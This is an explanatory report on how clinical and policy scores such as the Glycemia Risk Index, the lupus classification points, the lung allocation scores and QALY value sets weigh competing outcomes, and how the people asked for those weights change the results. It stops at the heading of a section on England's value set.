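The GRI clearly matches the clinicians' rankings better than TIR alone. At a TIR of about 50%, the clinicians' percentiles ranged from 44 to 97, so TIR left out something they cared about. Most of the missing information was how much of the out-of-range time was spent with low glucose. Adding that number to TIR closes about four-fifths of the gap in explained variance between TIR and the GRI, and the GRI's finer distinctions account for the rest. The GRI had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers fitted its weights to the same rankings.

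Two patients in the data show how the weights work. One had a TIR of 31% and no lows. The other had a TIR of 55%, but their glucose was very low 8% of the time and low another 7% of the time. Their GRIs were 76 and 75, and the clinicians also ranked them about equally.

### Lows against highs

According to the formula, an hour below 54 mg/dL is as bad as 1 hour 15 minutes between 54 and 69, nearly two hours above 250, or 3 hours 45 minutes between 181 and 250. These ratios differ sharply from those in the older curves. The table applies each method to one illustrative glucose value in each range. The columns have different units, so values can be compared only within a column.

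| Glucose | GRADE | Kovatchev's risk function | GRI points for each 1% of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mg/dL (very low) | 25 | 29 | 3.0 |
| 62 mg/dL (low) | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| 215 mg/dL (high) | 16 | 15 | 0.8 |
| 300 mg/dL (very high) | 26 | 34 | 1.6 |

Diabetes professionals supplied the numbers for both GRADE and the GRI, but a mild high is about three times as bad as a mild low on the GRADE curve, while a mild low is three times as bad as a mild high in the GRI. Klonoff and colleagues write that the GRI's steps roughly correspond to Kovatchev's curve. Both rise as glucose moves away from the target range, but Kovatchev's curve treats mild lows and mild highs almost equally.

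The difference is probably due partly to what each group was asked to rate. Hill's professionals rated single concentrations, and a glass of juice easily corrects a reading of 62. The GRI's clinicians saw two weeks of data, in which repeated mild lows suggest that a severe one may follow. They also knew the usual treatment targets, which allow most adults up to 25% of the time above 180 but less than 4% below 70. Someone who judges records by those limits will treat one percentage point of lows as far more serious than one point of highs.

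Lows have large weights in the GRI, but they contributed little to most patients' scores. The average patient in the sample had very low glucose 1.2% of the time and low glucose 2.5% of the time, so lows contributed fewer than 10 of the about 49 points in the average score. Time with very low glucose has nearly twice the weight of time with very high glucose, but it varied much less between patients, so differences in very high time affected the scores over three times as much. The good overall fit is therefore stronger evidence for the weights on highs than for the weights on lows.

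Like the Clarke grid, the formula also has abrupt jumps. A patient whose glucose stayed at 180 for two weeks would have a GRI of 0, and one whose glucose stayed at 181 would have a GRI of 80. Real glucose levels vary enough to smooth them out, but the jumps matter for anyone who invents test cases, because a small change in an invented record can change its score much more than a clinician would accept.

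*Development of a three-dimensional scoring model* (Dawnbringer, Hill and colleagues, 2024) scores hypoglycemia, hyperglycemia and variability separately from 0 (most alarming) to 100, using Kovatchev's two indices and a measure of how much and how often glucose swings. A patient's overall score is the lowest of the three, so, unlike in the GRI, good results on two can't make up for a bad result on the third.

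This rule also needs an exchange rate between lows and highs. When Dawnbringer and colleagues averaged all 14 days, highs dominated the overall score, and when they used only the worst day for lows, lows dominated. They settled on the worst half of the days for lows because the overall score then correlated almost equally with severe lows and severe highs. Equal correlation is another symmetry requirement, and it doesn't establish that severe lows and severe highs are equally bad.

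Five clinicians also compared 96 pairs of daily glucose curves and chose the more alarming curve in each pair. The majority agreed with the score on 86.5% of the pairs. But each set of pairs tested only one dimension, so the result doesn't show whether the clinicians would weigh low glucose against high glucose as the score does.

### What a GRI of 79 means

A GRI of 79 means clinicians would be expected to rank the record as worse than about 79% of the 225 in the sample. It doesn't measure the amount of harm. Converting average ranks to percentiles spreads the records evenly from 0 to 100, whether neighbouring records differ a lot or hardly at all. The step from 20 to 40 covers as many patients in the sample as the step from 70 to 90, but the second could involve a much larger increase in danger, or a smaller one.

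The percentile also depends on who was in the sample. Patients with type 1 diabetes on injections had an average GRI of 78, compared with 26 for those on a hybrid closed loop. If everyone in the sample had used a closed loop, a record that now scores 50 would probably have been among the worst, and the regression would have produced different weights. A hospital can still use the published formula as a fixed measure, since the weights don't change with each new patient, but it shouldn't interpret a fall in GRI from 60 to 30 as halving a patient's risk.

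Averaging hides disagreement between the clinicians. Suppose that half of the 22 clinicians who see a record are alarmed by its lows and rank it worst of five, while the other half are reassured by its high TIR and rank it best. Its average rank is then the same as that of a record everyone ranks in the middle. The GRI treats the two records alike, although a model that ranked the first one worst would match half the clinicians. Klonoff and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians from other regions or specialities might have produced different rankings.

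The formula predicts even the clinicians' average ranking only approximately. The typical error is 9 percentile points for one record and, if the errors are independent, nearly 13 for the difference between two. If the errors also follow a bell curve, two records whose GRIs differ by 10 points would be in the opposite order in the clinicians' ranking about one time in five, and two that differ by 5 points about one time in three. Anyone who uses the GRI to mark comparisons as right or wrong should therefore leave out close pairs or give them less weight.

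### From rankings to outcomes

Michael Kohn, one of the GRI's developers, told Healio that treating the rankings as a guide to patients' real risks takes a "leap of faith". The 2022 paper calls the lack of outcome data its most important limitation. However, the Diabetes Technology Society (2022) had already listed predicting outcomes in intervention studies as one of the index's uses when it announced the GRI.

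Klonoff and colleagues gave an indirect reason to expect the GRI to predict complications. It correlates closely with time in range, which studies had linked to long-term complications. This is plausible, but the link would come mainly from the highs, which drive both measures, so it would not show that lows deserve three times the weight of mild highs. To show that, researchers would need to count severe lows and their consequences as well as damage to eyes, kidneys and arteries, and then decide how bad a seizure is compared with a loss of sight.

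Recent studies have mostly used indirect markers of health. *The Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) as a Biomarker for Subclinical Endothelial Dysfunction* (Di Martino, Angelino et al., 2025) measured cells that help repair blood vessels in 132 adults with type 1 diabetes. Patients with higher GRIs had lower counts of several types of these cells, but the counts were not associated with HbA1c, the standard blood test for average glucose over two to three months. The counts did not fall steadily from one GRI zone to the next. The study also took all its measurements at one time, so it can't show whether poor glucose control reduced the cells.

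*Association between glycemia risk index and carotid intima-media thickness* (Zhao, Heng and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger result, but it deserves less trust. In 450 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, the GRI identified those with thickened neck artery walls with an AUROC of 0.87. The paper reports an odds ratio of 7.2 for the quarter of patients with the highest GRIs, but its table labels the same number a regression coefficient. If the table is right, the odds ratio would be over 1,300, which isn't believable. The paper also lists a kidney filtration rate of 14 mL/min as typical of every group, which would mean severe kidney failure, though the study excluded patients with severe organ dysfunction. None of the patients had taken glucose-lowering drugs in the previous three months, whereas everyone whose record the 330 clinicians ranked was using insulin.

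The best-designed of these studies, *Impact of continuous glucose monitoring on glycaemic risk index* (Pylov, Sterner Isaksson and colleagues, 2026), looked at response to treatment. It reanalysed data from 125 adults with type 1 diabetes who, in a Swedish randomised trial, spent 26 weeks using a CGM and 26 weeks using finger-prick tests. The average GRI was 9.8 points lower with the CGM. The improvement was 0.53 standard deviations for the GRI and 0.19 for TIR, and the researchers, who include Klonoff, conclude that the GRI is more responsive to treatment.

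The GRI responded better than TIR, but time below 54 mg/dL responded more than either, with an improvement of 0.64. The CGM mainly reduced lows. The hypoglycemia component fell by 1.8 and the hyperglycemia component by 2.8, but after weighting, the lows account for slightly more than half of the fall in the GRI. An index that weights lows heavily will look responsive in a trial of a treatment that prevents them. If the treatment had mainly reduced highs, TIR might have done as well.

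### Children and other groups

Klonoff and colleagues wrote that the GRI should not be applied to children or pregnant women until it had been validated for them, but researchers soon began to calculate it for children. *Association of the Glycemia Risk Index With Glycemic Metrics and Sensor Usage* (Alzubaidi, El Enezi and colleagues, 2025) reports GRI scores for 147 children with type 1 diabetes in Saudi Arabia, whose glucose was very high 39% of the time on average.

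At least a quarter of these children scored the maximum of 100, and the index doesn't show improvement while the uncapped score stays above that. A child whose glucose is very high 80% of the time and otherwise in range has an uncapped score of 1.6 × 80 = 128, which is reduced to 100. If better treatment cuts the very high time to 65%, the uncapped score falls to 104, but the child still scores 100. The cap makes little difference in a sample like the original one, but it hides progress among the patients who most need to improve.

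The children's GRIs also fell as time in mild lows rose, even though mild lows add to the score. Alzubaidi and colleagues suggest that families may have been avoiding extreme highs and accepting milder deviations. A simpler explanation is that the percentages of time in each range add up to 100, so a child who spends most of the day above 250 has little time left for lows. In this group, the GRI mostly measured severe highs, and TIR contained nearly the same information (a correlation of −0.94).

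None of this tests whether the weights are right for children. Testing that would require clinicians to rank children's records, and they might well rank them differently from adults' records. A young child may not recognise or report low blood glucose, which could justify giving it a larger weight than in adults.

### The 2026 consensus report

In October 2025, a panel of CGM experts met in Burlingame, California, to discuss what the GRI was useful for. *Integrating the Glycemia Risk Index Into Clinical Practice and Research* (Umpierrez, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reported their conclusions the following March. The panel unanimously recommended that CGM manufacturers and software developers add the GRI to their platforms for people who use insulin. It heard about the index's use in adults, children, and people with cancer whose medicines can affect glucose, and it called for more work on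 patients who don't use insulin.

About half of the report's 44 authors, including Klonoff, had also signed the 2022 paper. The unanimous vote therefore shows that specialists who know the index well support it, but it is weak evidence of what an independent panel would have concluded. Williams and colleagues, including Klonoff, were more cautious about composite glucose measures in general in a review published four months later. They examined 36 CGM measures and found that many of the newer and composite ones lacked standard thresholds or a clear relationship to clinical outcomes.

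Umpierrez and colleagues also name the GRI as a reference for measuring the accuracy of AI models meant to rate CGM records as clinicians would. The GRI suits this purpose in some ways. Its formula is public, its developers finalized it before any such model was tested, and its weights come from far more judges than those of most medical indices.

The GRI summarizes the clinicians' rankings but can differ from them; the two had a correlation of 0.95 in the original data. A model that exactly reproduced the clinicians' average ranking of those records would not score perfectly against the GRI, while a spreadsheet containing the formula would. Where the two disagree about a record, the clinicians' rankings are the better reference for a model that is supposed to judge as they do.

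## Asking people for the weights directly, and how their answers differ

The Glycemia Risk Index's weights for low and high glucose were inferred from clinicians' rankings of whole glucose records. Other developers have asked panels for weights directly, for scores used to classify lupus, allocate donor lungs and combine the results of heart trials. The answers depend on how the question is worded and who answers it.

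### Ratios and rankings

In the *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, judges give ratios. They take the criteria two at a time and say how many times as important one is as the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

Suppose a judge compares three criteria for choosing who gets a donor lung: urgency (how soon the patient will die without it), survival (how long the patient will live with it), and distance (how far the lung must travel). The judge calls urgency twice as important as survival and six times as important as distance, and survival four times as important as distance. Each cell below shows the row's importance divided by the column's.

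| | Urgency | Survival | Distance | Geometric mean of the row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.29 | 59% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 1.26 | 32% |
| Distance | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.35 | 9% |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three ratios. Each weight is one of the geometric means divided by the sum of all three means.

The judge's answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency is twice as important as survival, and survival is four times as important as distance, then urgency should be eight times as important as distance, but the judge said six. The final weights are a compromise, with urgency weighted 6.6 times as heavily as distance. AHP also produces a consistency ratio, which compares the judge's inconsistency with that of random answers. Here it is 0.008, far below Saaty's usual limit of 0.1.

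Comparing every pair of criteria becomes laborious as the number of criteria grows. García-Zamora, Labella and Figueira (2025), in *The Tournament Tree Method for preference elicitation in Multi-criteria decision-making*, note that m criteria require m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for ten criteria. Their alternative needs only m − 1, or nine. But those nine answers can't contradict one another, so the builder can't use contradictions to detect a confused judge.

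A judge's answers can be perfectly consistent even when the question is unclear. Whether urgency is "more important" than distance depends on how much of each is at stake. An extra ten miles hardly matters, but an extra 2,000 miles might ruin the lung. AHP lets judges leave these amounts unstated, so two judges with the same values can give different ratios because they imagined different distances.

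Pairwise ranking avoids this by showing concrete cases. Paul Hansen and Franz Ombler, founders of the software company 1000minds, described their version, PAPRIKA, in *A new method for scoring additive multi-attribute value models* (2008). The name is short for "Potentially All Pairwise RanKings of all possible Alternatives" (1000minds, *What is the PAPRIKA method?*). The judge sees two partial profiles that differ on only two criteria, with each profile better on one, and picks the profile that should rank higher.

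Suppose each criterion in the lung example has two levels. A patient will live for either three weeks or a year without a transplant, and for either one year or five years with one. The donor is either 1,000 miles away or 50.

1. One patient has three weeks left and would gain a year. Another has a year left and would gain five. The judge picks the first, so urgency outweighs survival.
2. One patient would live five years but is far away, and another would live one year but is nearby. The judge picks the first, so survival outweighs distance.
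3. The software infers that urgency outweighs distance and skips that question. It can then ask whether urgency outweighs survival and distance together, and the judge says yes.

Those answers settle the order of all eight possible patients but not the weights. Weights of 59, 32 and 9 fit them, and so do 90, 6 and 4. The difference matters when someone scores a case between the levels. If a patient halfway up the urgency scale gets half the points, that patient ranks just below one with only the survival advantage under the first set (29.5 against 32) and far above under the second (45 against 6). Adding levels produces more questions and narrows the range of weights that fit, but a judge who only chooses between patients still never says how much better one is than the other.

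### Points for lupus

Lupus is an autoimmune disease that can affect almost any organ, and two patients may have no symptom in common. Researchers who recruit patients for trials therefore need a shared rule for who counts as having it. For decades, according to *New Criteria for Lupus*, they required any four of 11 criteria, in effect weighting all 11 equally. *Diagnostic accuracy of the European League against rheumatism/American College of Rheumatology-2019* points out that the 1997 version of this rule could exclude even a patient whose biopsy showed lupus in the kidneys and whose blood contained the typical antibodies.

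In 2019, the European League Against Rheumatism and the American College of Rheumatology replaced the count of lupus criteria with a points score. Experts proposed criteria and narrowed them down through Delphi rounds and meetings. A panel then used the 1000minds software to compare pairs of partly described patients and choose which patient was more likely to have lupus. The developers simplified the resulting weights to whole numbers and set the threshold at 10 points.

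To be classified as having lupus, a patient must first test positive for antinuclear antibodies and then score at least 10 points. Fever adds 2 points, joint inflammation 6, and the most serious classes of lupus kidney disease 10. Someone with fever and inflamed joints has 8 points, but a low level of one complement protein in the blood adds 3 and brings the total to 11. The criteria fall into ten groups, and only the highest score in each group counts. For example, a rash and mouth ulcers belong to the same group, so a patient with both gets points for only one. This rule avoids the kind of double counting found in Apgar's score.

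The developers reported a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 93.4% in their validation cohort. The 1997 rule had the same specificity but a sensitivity of only 82.8%. A 2012 rule, which also counted criteria but required at least one clinical and one immunological finding, had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 83.7%.

Weighting doesn't always help this much. *Validation and optimization of classification criteria for childhood-onset systemic lupus erythematosus* found that the 2012 count and the 2019 points were equally accurate, at 96.6%, in a group of Chinese children. The experts' threshold of 10 held up well in this group, since it was also the cut-off that best separated the children with lupus from the others.

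The panel was judging how likely a disease was, so its weights could in principle be wrong about the facts. But there is no decisive test for lupus to check them against. *Challenges in the diagnosis of systemic lupus erythematosus* explains that experienced clinicians make the diagnosis by considering all the evidence together, and that classification criteria mainly serve research. A sensitivity of 96% therefore means that the points identified 96% of the patients whom other specialists had diagnosed with lupus.

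The choice of criteria also changes who is classified as having lupus. *Assessment of EULAR/ACR-2019, SLICC-2012 and ACR-1997 Classification Criteria in SLE* found that only 51.9% of its patients with long-standing lupus met all three sets of criteria. The study suggests that the newer sets identify more patients because they give more weight to blood tests, whereas the 1997 set gives more weight to skin symptoms.

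### Who gets the next lung

Weights for donor lungs have no diagnosis to match, and they decide who waits. Before 2005, American hospitals gave lungs to the people who had been on the list longest. Nearly 30% of candidates died before a transplant, according to *Lung Transplantation in a New Era in the Field of Cystic Fibrosis*. The lung allocation score then replaced waiting time with two predictions: W, the number of days a patient would live during the next year without a transplant, and T, the number of days the patient would live during the first year after one. The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance (2024) gives the formula as

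raw score = T − 2W

lung allocation score = 100 × (raw score + 730) / 1,095

Subtracting W once gives the days of life gained in the first year. Subtracting it again gives urgency extra weight, which can reverse a decision. Suppose one patient would live 100 days without a transplant and 250 with one, and another would live 180 days without one and 350 with one. The second would gain 170 days and the first only 150, but the first scores 71 and the second 66, so the first gets the lung.

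The score ranked candidates within fixed geographic limits. Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022) describe in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* how a candidate 248 nautical miles from the donor came before a sicker one at 252, because hospitals offered lungs first to candidates within 250 miles. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, wanted a single score that included distance with all the other factors.

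*A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) first estimated the weights implied by the existing rules, by fitting them to the rankings that the allocation computer had produced. This is policy capturing applied to a computer program's rankings instead of a person's judgments. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) also ran an analytic hierarchy process (AHP) exercise with its lung committee and another with the public. The table uses the minutes in which OPTN (2020) compared the results, and the weights in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*.

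| | Old rules | Committee, AHP | Public, AHP | 2023 score | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on distance and logistics | 81% (inferred) | 9% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Weight on being a child | 4% (inferred) | 26% | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Urgency's share of the weight on urgency and survival together | 67% | 75% | 56% or less in every group | 50% | 50% |

Distance got 81% of the weight as a result of drawing a circle around the donor hospital and working outward, and probably nobody had ever decided that it deserved that much.

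The committee and the public disagreed most about urgency. One attendee suggested that members of the public might have been thinking of long-term survival, when the question was about the first year after a transplant. AHP allows this kind of ambiguity. The score OPTN eventually adopted counts survival over five years, which may be closer to what those people had in mind.

The results probably also depended on who took part. Of nearly 200 participants, 44% worked in transplant hospitals and 31% were classed as patients. Two-thirds of those classed as patients were transplant recipients or their relatives, and only 17% were people still waiting or their relatives. People who already have a new lung might well care more about the years after a transplant than about surviving the wait. Staff of the organizations that collect organs gave more weight than other participants to logistics, which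 they handle. OPTN's staff thought informed participation mattered more than a large sample, but an informed group can still be unrepresentative.

Valapour and colleagues then simulated how different weights would affect the people on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019. Under the old rules, 435 candidates died waiting. With distance weighted at 10%, 260 died if urgency and survival counted equally and 231 died if urgency counted double. Equal weights gave more transplants to the people likely to live longest afterwards. From these results, a committee member can see that equal weights led to 29 more simulated deaths on the waiting list over two years than counting urgency double, which the phrase "twice as important" does not convey.

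### The blood type correction

The new composite allocation score for lungs took effect on 9 March 2023. Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, report that transplants to candidates with blood type O fell from 308 to 276 in the first three months, while transplants to candidates with every other blood type rose. Candidates with type O can accept lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs also suit almost anyone else.

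The simulations had predicted a gain for type O candidates, but an error let those candidates receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so type O did not appear to be a disadvantage. The same error is a reason for some caution about the simulated death counts above.

OPTN corrected the score within months. According to OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023), public comment opened on 24 August and the Board approved the change on 22 September. The change took effect five days later, as OPTN had expected.

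| Blood type | Points from March 2023 | Points from 27 September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| O | 0.455 | 5 |
| B | 0.2439 | 2.2382 |
| A | 0.0455 | 0.3032 |
| AB | 0 | 0 |

Blood type had a weight of 5% both before and after the correction. OPTN changed only the rating scale, which determines how many of those 5 points each candidate gets. Under the first scale, type O received less than a tenth of them. The correction raised type O's lead over type A from 0.4 points to 4.7. The people in the AHP exercise had compared "candidate biology" with other broad criteria, so no one could have found the problem from their answers.

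When the committee discussed the correction, a member relayed a concern that type O candidates would now gain too many points, called this subjective, and pointed to the modelling (OPTN, 2023). Lyden and colleagues' results suggest that the correction did not go too far. After adjustment for other differences, type O candidates had been receiving transplants at 40% of the rate for type A, and the new points raised this to 52% of that rate.

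The correction mostly moved lungs from one group of candidates to another. Lyden and colleagues estimated that if it had applied from the start, type O candidates would have received about 58 more transplants by late September 2023 and type A candidates about 48 fewer. Around 105 people would still have died waiting, but four or five of those deaths would have shifted from type O to type A. Lungs also travelled further. OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* puts the median distance at 417 nautical miles after the correction, compared with 379 before it and 193 under the old system.

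### More weight for distance

In October 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, reported that more lungs had been going to patients out of sequence since the 2023 score took effect. About 15% of lungs went out of sequence in 2024. Staff sometimes skip names on the list when they must place a lung quickly, especially when many distant hospitals appear near the top. HRSA's point was reasonable, because weights can't make allocation fair if staff don't follow the list.

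The lung committee decided against giving distance more weight. According to the minutes published by OPTN (2025), all 12 members who voted wanted no change while they monitored the trend, which was already improving. Simulations suggested that more weight on distance would lead to slightly fewer transplants for children and for short candidates, who need small lungs. A representative of the national transplant registry warned that disadvantages multiply for someone who is short and has type O blood. If the Board insisted on a change, nine members preferred raising the weight on distance to 15% with a revised scale, and three abstained.

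Three days later, the Board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight from 10% to 15% as an emergency measure (OPTN, 2025). The change took effect in May 2026, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group that opposes it.

OPTN shrank the other weights in proportion, so urgency went from 25% to 23.6% and blood type from 5% to 4.7%. These reductions were small, but the full points for distance rose from 40% to 64% of the full points for urgency.

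The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT, 2026) objected that out-of-sequence lung placements had returned to their earlier level before the vote. It also argued that the Board had no good evidence that the new weight would reduce them further. Public comment closed in July 2026. Under the Board's resolution, the change lapses after 12 months unless the Board makes it permanent.

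The Board was trying to get staff to follow the list. It had not found that anyone cared more about distance than in 2020, when the public gave distance and logistics about 10% of the weight. An AI model whose ranking of candidates matched the score in April 2026 could therefore have failed the same test in June, although nobody had changed their mind about the patients.

### Death, stroke and heart attack

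Deaths in heart trials are now rare enough that a trial counting only deaths would need a huge number of patients, so researchers combine deaths with strokes, heart attacks and other events in one *composite endpoint*. *The empirical estimate of the survival and variance* explains that the usual analysis counts each patient's first event and gives it full weight, whether it is a death or a heart attack. *Delphi-Consensus Weights for Ischemic and Bleeding Events* cites a review in which the combined events differed in importance in 70% of trials with such an endpoint.

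A survey published in 2014 asked each respondent to divide 25 points among five events, listed in random order, according to how much each event should count. The respondents were 785 patients of a heart practice in Kansas City and 164 authors of major trials of statins and of procedures to reopen or bypass blocked heart arteries. The table rescales the averages to 100.

| Event | All patients | Trial authors | Patients under 45 | Patients 85 and over |
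|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 25 | 40 | 41 | 11 |
| Heart attack | 28 | 25 | 21 | 27 |
| Stroke | 27 | 21 | 17 | 40 |
| Procedure to restore blood flow to the heart | 12 | 8 | 13 | 12 |
| Hospital stay for angina | 7 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

On average, the patients considered a heart attack or stroke slightly worse than death. The trial authors rated a heart attack about 0.6 times as bad as death and a stroke about half as bad. But patients under 45 gave much the same weights as the trial authors, while those over 85 considered a stroke more than three times as bad as death. Much of the gap between patients and researchers therefore comes from older patients. The middle half of patients gave death between 12 and 40 points, so the average of 25 describes few of them well. Anyone who builds a score by averaging over groups with opposed views will have the same problem.

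Patients presumably know better than researchers what they are willing to lose. A woman of 88 may fear years of dependence more than an earlier death, and trial data can't show that she is wrong to. It is less clear whether the patients were drawing on experience of the events. Only 25% had had a heart attack and 11% a stroke, and the weights these patients gave did not differ significantly from those of the others.

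The trial authors know that a "heart attack" in a trial can be anything from a small rise in a blood marker to the heart failing to pump enough blood, but the survey didn't define the term. In *Are component endpoints equal?*, heart patients rated more precisely described events on a scale where death within 24 hours counts as 1. A minor heart attack with symptoms lasting less than three months scored 0.027, and a major one causing permanent disability scored 0.726. A major stroke causing permanent disability scored 1.209, worse than death. If the Kansas City patients imagined the disabling kind of heart attack and the researchers imagined the average one in a trial, the two groups could have disagreed without having different values. A better survey would describe each event and state how often it leads to disability.

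These weights can reverse a trial's conclusion. The table shows how two invented treatments change the number of events per 1,000 patients, compared with standard care. The totals include every event, not just each patient's first, and are expressed in equivalent deaths, so a negative total means the treatment does more good than harm.

| | Treatment X | Treatment Y |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | +10 | −5 |
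| Heart attacks | −6 | 0 |
| Strokes | −8 | 0 |
| Procedures to restore blood flow | 0 | +20 |
| Total, all events equal | −4.0 | +15.0 |
| Total, patients' weights | −5.4 | +4.6 |
| Total, trial authors' weights | +2.0 | −1.0 |

Patients' average weights favour X and count against Y, while the trial authors' weights give the opposite results. Counting all events equally gives the same results as the patients' weights here, but only by coincidence. It exaggerates Y's harm threefold because it treats a repeat procedure as equivalent to a death.

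One weighted method starts each patient with a value of 1, subtracts part of what remains after each non-fatal event, and subtracts all of it at death. No event can count for more than death, so a researcher who uses this method rules out the average Kansas City patient's weights before the trial begins. Adding up weighted events has no such limit, and researchers who choose that method can publish both sets of weights in advance and report whether the treatment does better under each.

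## QALY weights: trading life years against health

Weights for death, stroke and heart attack can help a health service choose between two heart drugs, but not between a heart drug and a hip replacement. To compare treatments across all of medicine, health economists use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies each year of life by a weight for the person's state of health. Full health has a weight of 1 and being dead has 0, so four years in a state with a weight of 0.5 count as two QALYs. A negative weight means people consider the state worse than being dead.

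### Four ways to ask

In the *standard gamble*, a person chooses between living in the state for certain and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills at once. The interviewer changes p until the two options seem equally good. If the person would rather be dead than in the state, the choice is between certain death and a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise leaves the person in the state.

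The *time trade-off* uses time instead of risk. In the version Devlin, Shah and colleagues used in England (*Valuing health-related quality of life*, 2018), the person compares ten years in the state with a shorter life of t years in full health. If the person considers immediate death better than ten years in the state, the interviewer adds ten healthy years to the start of both lives. The person then compares ten healthy years followed by ten in the state with t healthy years followed by death.

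On a *visual analogue scale*, the person marks both the health state and being dead on a line from 0 (the worst health imaginable) to 100 (the best).

| Method | State better than dead | State worse than dead |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | p. Options equal at 80%: 0.8 | −p / (1 − p). Options equal at 40%: −0.67 |
| Time trade-off | t / 10. Lives equal at 5 years: 0.5 | (t − 10) / 10. Lives equal at 5 years: −0.5 |
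| Visual analogue scale | (state − dead) / (100 − dead). Marks at 55 and 10: 0.5 | same formula. Marks at 1 and 10: −0.1 |

In a *discrete choice experiment*, people only choose which of two health states is better. If 75% choose state A over state B, the usual statistical model (a logit) places A above B by ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.1 units. These units have no fixed relation to life and death, so researchers need answers to other questions to convert them to QALY weights. Suppose the worst state is 6 units below full health based on the choices, and 1.2 below on the QALY scale based on time trade-off answers. Each unit then equals 0.2 on the QALY scale, so A's weight is 0.22 higher than B's.

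Choices of this kind alone can't show whether a state is worse than dead. *Expert evaluation of EQ-5D-5L* (Fiebig, 2019) recommends also describing how long each state lasts. If people then prefer a shorter time in a state to a longer one, they consider that state worse than dead.

The methods often give different weights for the same state. Take someone who thinks a year with chronic back pain is half as good as a healthy year. In the gamble, this person may be too afraid of dying to accept even odds and insist on a 70% chance of success, which gives a weight of 0.7. In the time trade-off, the years given up come last, and people tend to care less about distant years. If this person discounts the future by 5% a year, about 4.4 healthy years would seem as good as ten years with back pain, for a weight of 0.44. Someone who hates giving up any life would give a higher answer. The visual scale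 involves no sacrifice, and people tend to spread states along the line, which can make a mild problem look serious.

These are known biases, but correcting for them requires knowing how much each person fears risk or discounts the future. Brouwer, in *The EQ-5D-5L valuation set for England*, points out that there is no gold standard for the methods or the weights, because nobody can observe the preferences directly.

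### From a few judges to the public

The first QALY-like weights were guesses. *The QALY at 50* (Spencer, Rivero-Arias and colleagues, 2022) reports that a 1968 American study of kidney disease assumed, with no supporting data, that a transplant gave about 25% more quality-adjusted life than dialysis.

In 1970, two groups independently proposed ways to replace such guesses. In New York, Sol Fanshel, an engineer, and James Bush, a doctor, described a series of states from mild dissatisfaction to coma. They suggested asking people to trade good health against length of life, or to compare groups of different sizes in different states of health. An example of the second question, now called the *person trade-off*, is how many people a service would have to cure of one condition to do as much good as curing one person of another. In Ontario, George Torrance invented the time trade-off as a simpler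 alternative to the standard gamble, and described both methods with colleagues in a 1972 paper. He also used surveys to value life with a kidney transplant and life on dialysis.

British researchers first used a different method. In 1978, Rachel Rosser and Paul Kind asked roughly 70 people how many times more ill one patient was than another. The judges included doctors, nurses, patients and healthy volunteers. The answers produced the *Rosser matrix*, a table of 29 combinations of disability and distress. In its best-known version, being unable to work but free of distress has a weight of 0.946, and being confined to bed in severe distress has a weight of −1.486.

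The groups of judges disagreed, although the matrix has only one number for each state. Each group was too small to show much about what doctors or patients in general thought, but the study did show that a pooled value depends on the mix of judges, as the donor lung exercise did decades later. When the economist Alan Williams used the matrix in 1985 to argue for more of some treatments and less of others, he used the values of about 70 people to represent those of the country.

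The next British survey was far larger and drew its judges from the general public. In 1993, interviewers put time trade-off questions to 3,395 adults. The states came from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each of the five dimensions had three levels: no problems, some problems and extreme problems. A state's code lists the levels in that order, so someone in state 11223 can walk and wash without difficulty, has some problems with usual activities and moderate pain, and is extremely anxious or depressed. (Researchers who build disability weights, which measure the burden of disease, later made a similar move to the public.)

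The three levels make 243 possible states, and the survey covered 42 of them. Paul Dolan fitted a regression to the answers and in 1997 published a *value set*, a table of weights for all 243. Its calculation for state 11223 is as follows.

| Feature of state 11223 | Loss |
|---|---|
| Any problem at all | 0.081 |
| Mobility, level 1 | 0 |
| Self-care, level 1 | 0 |
| Usual activities, level 2 | 0.036 |
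| Pain or discomfort, level 2 | 0.123 |
| Anxiety or depression, level 3 | 0.236 |
| At least one dimension at level 3 | 0.269 |
| Total loss | 0.745 |
| Weight (1 − total loss) | 0.255 |

The largest loss is the penalty for having any dimension at level 3, which applies only once, however many dimensions are at that level. If treatment reduces this patient's anxiety to level 2, the weight rises from 0.255 to 0.689, a gain of 0.434. If the patient also has extreme pain that the treatment doesn't relieve, the penalty remains and the same reduction in anxiety raises the weight by only 0.165. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) counts 211 of the 243 states as subject to the penalty.

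About a third of the states have negative weights, which depend on how the researchers rescaled the survey answers. For states worse than dead, the 1993 survey offered a choice between immediate death and a ten-year life that began in the state and ended with x healthy years. A respondent who considered the two equal implied a weight of −x / (10 − x) for the state. Someone who needed 9.75 healthy years to make up for three months in the state therefore implied a weight of −39, and a few such answers could dominate an average. The researchers rescaled negative answers to −x / 10, which turns −39 into −0.975. They had good reason to limit the influence of extreme answers, but the rescaling also reduced the weight of less extreme ones, so an answer of five years, which implied −1, was recorded as −0.5.

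### The disputed value set for England

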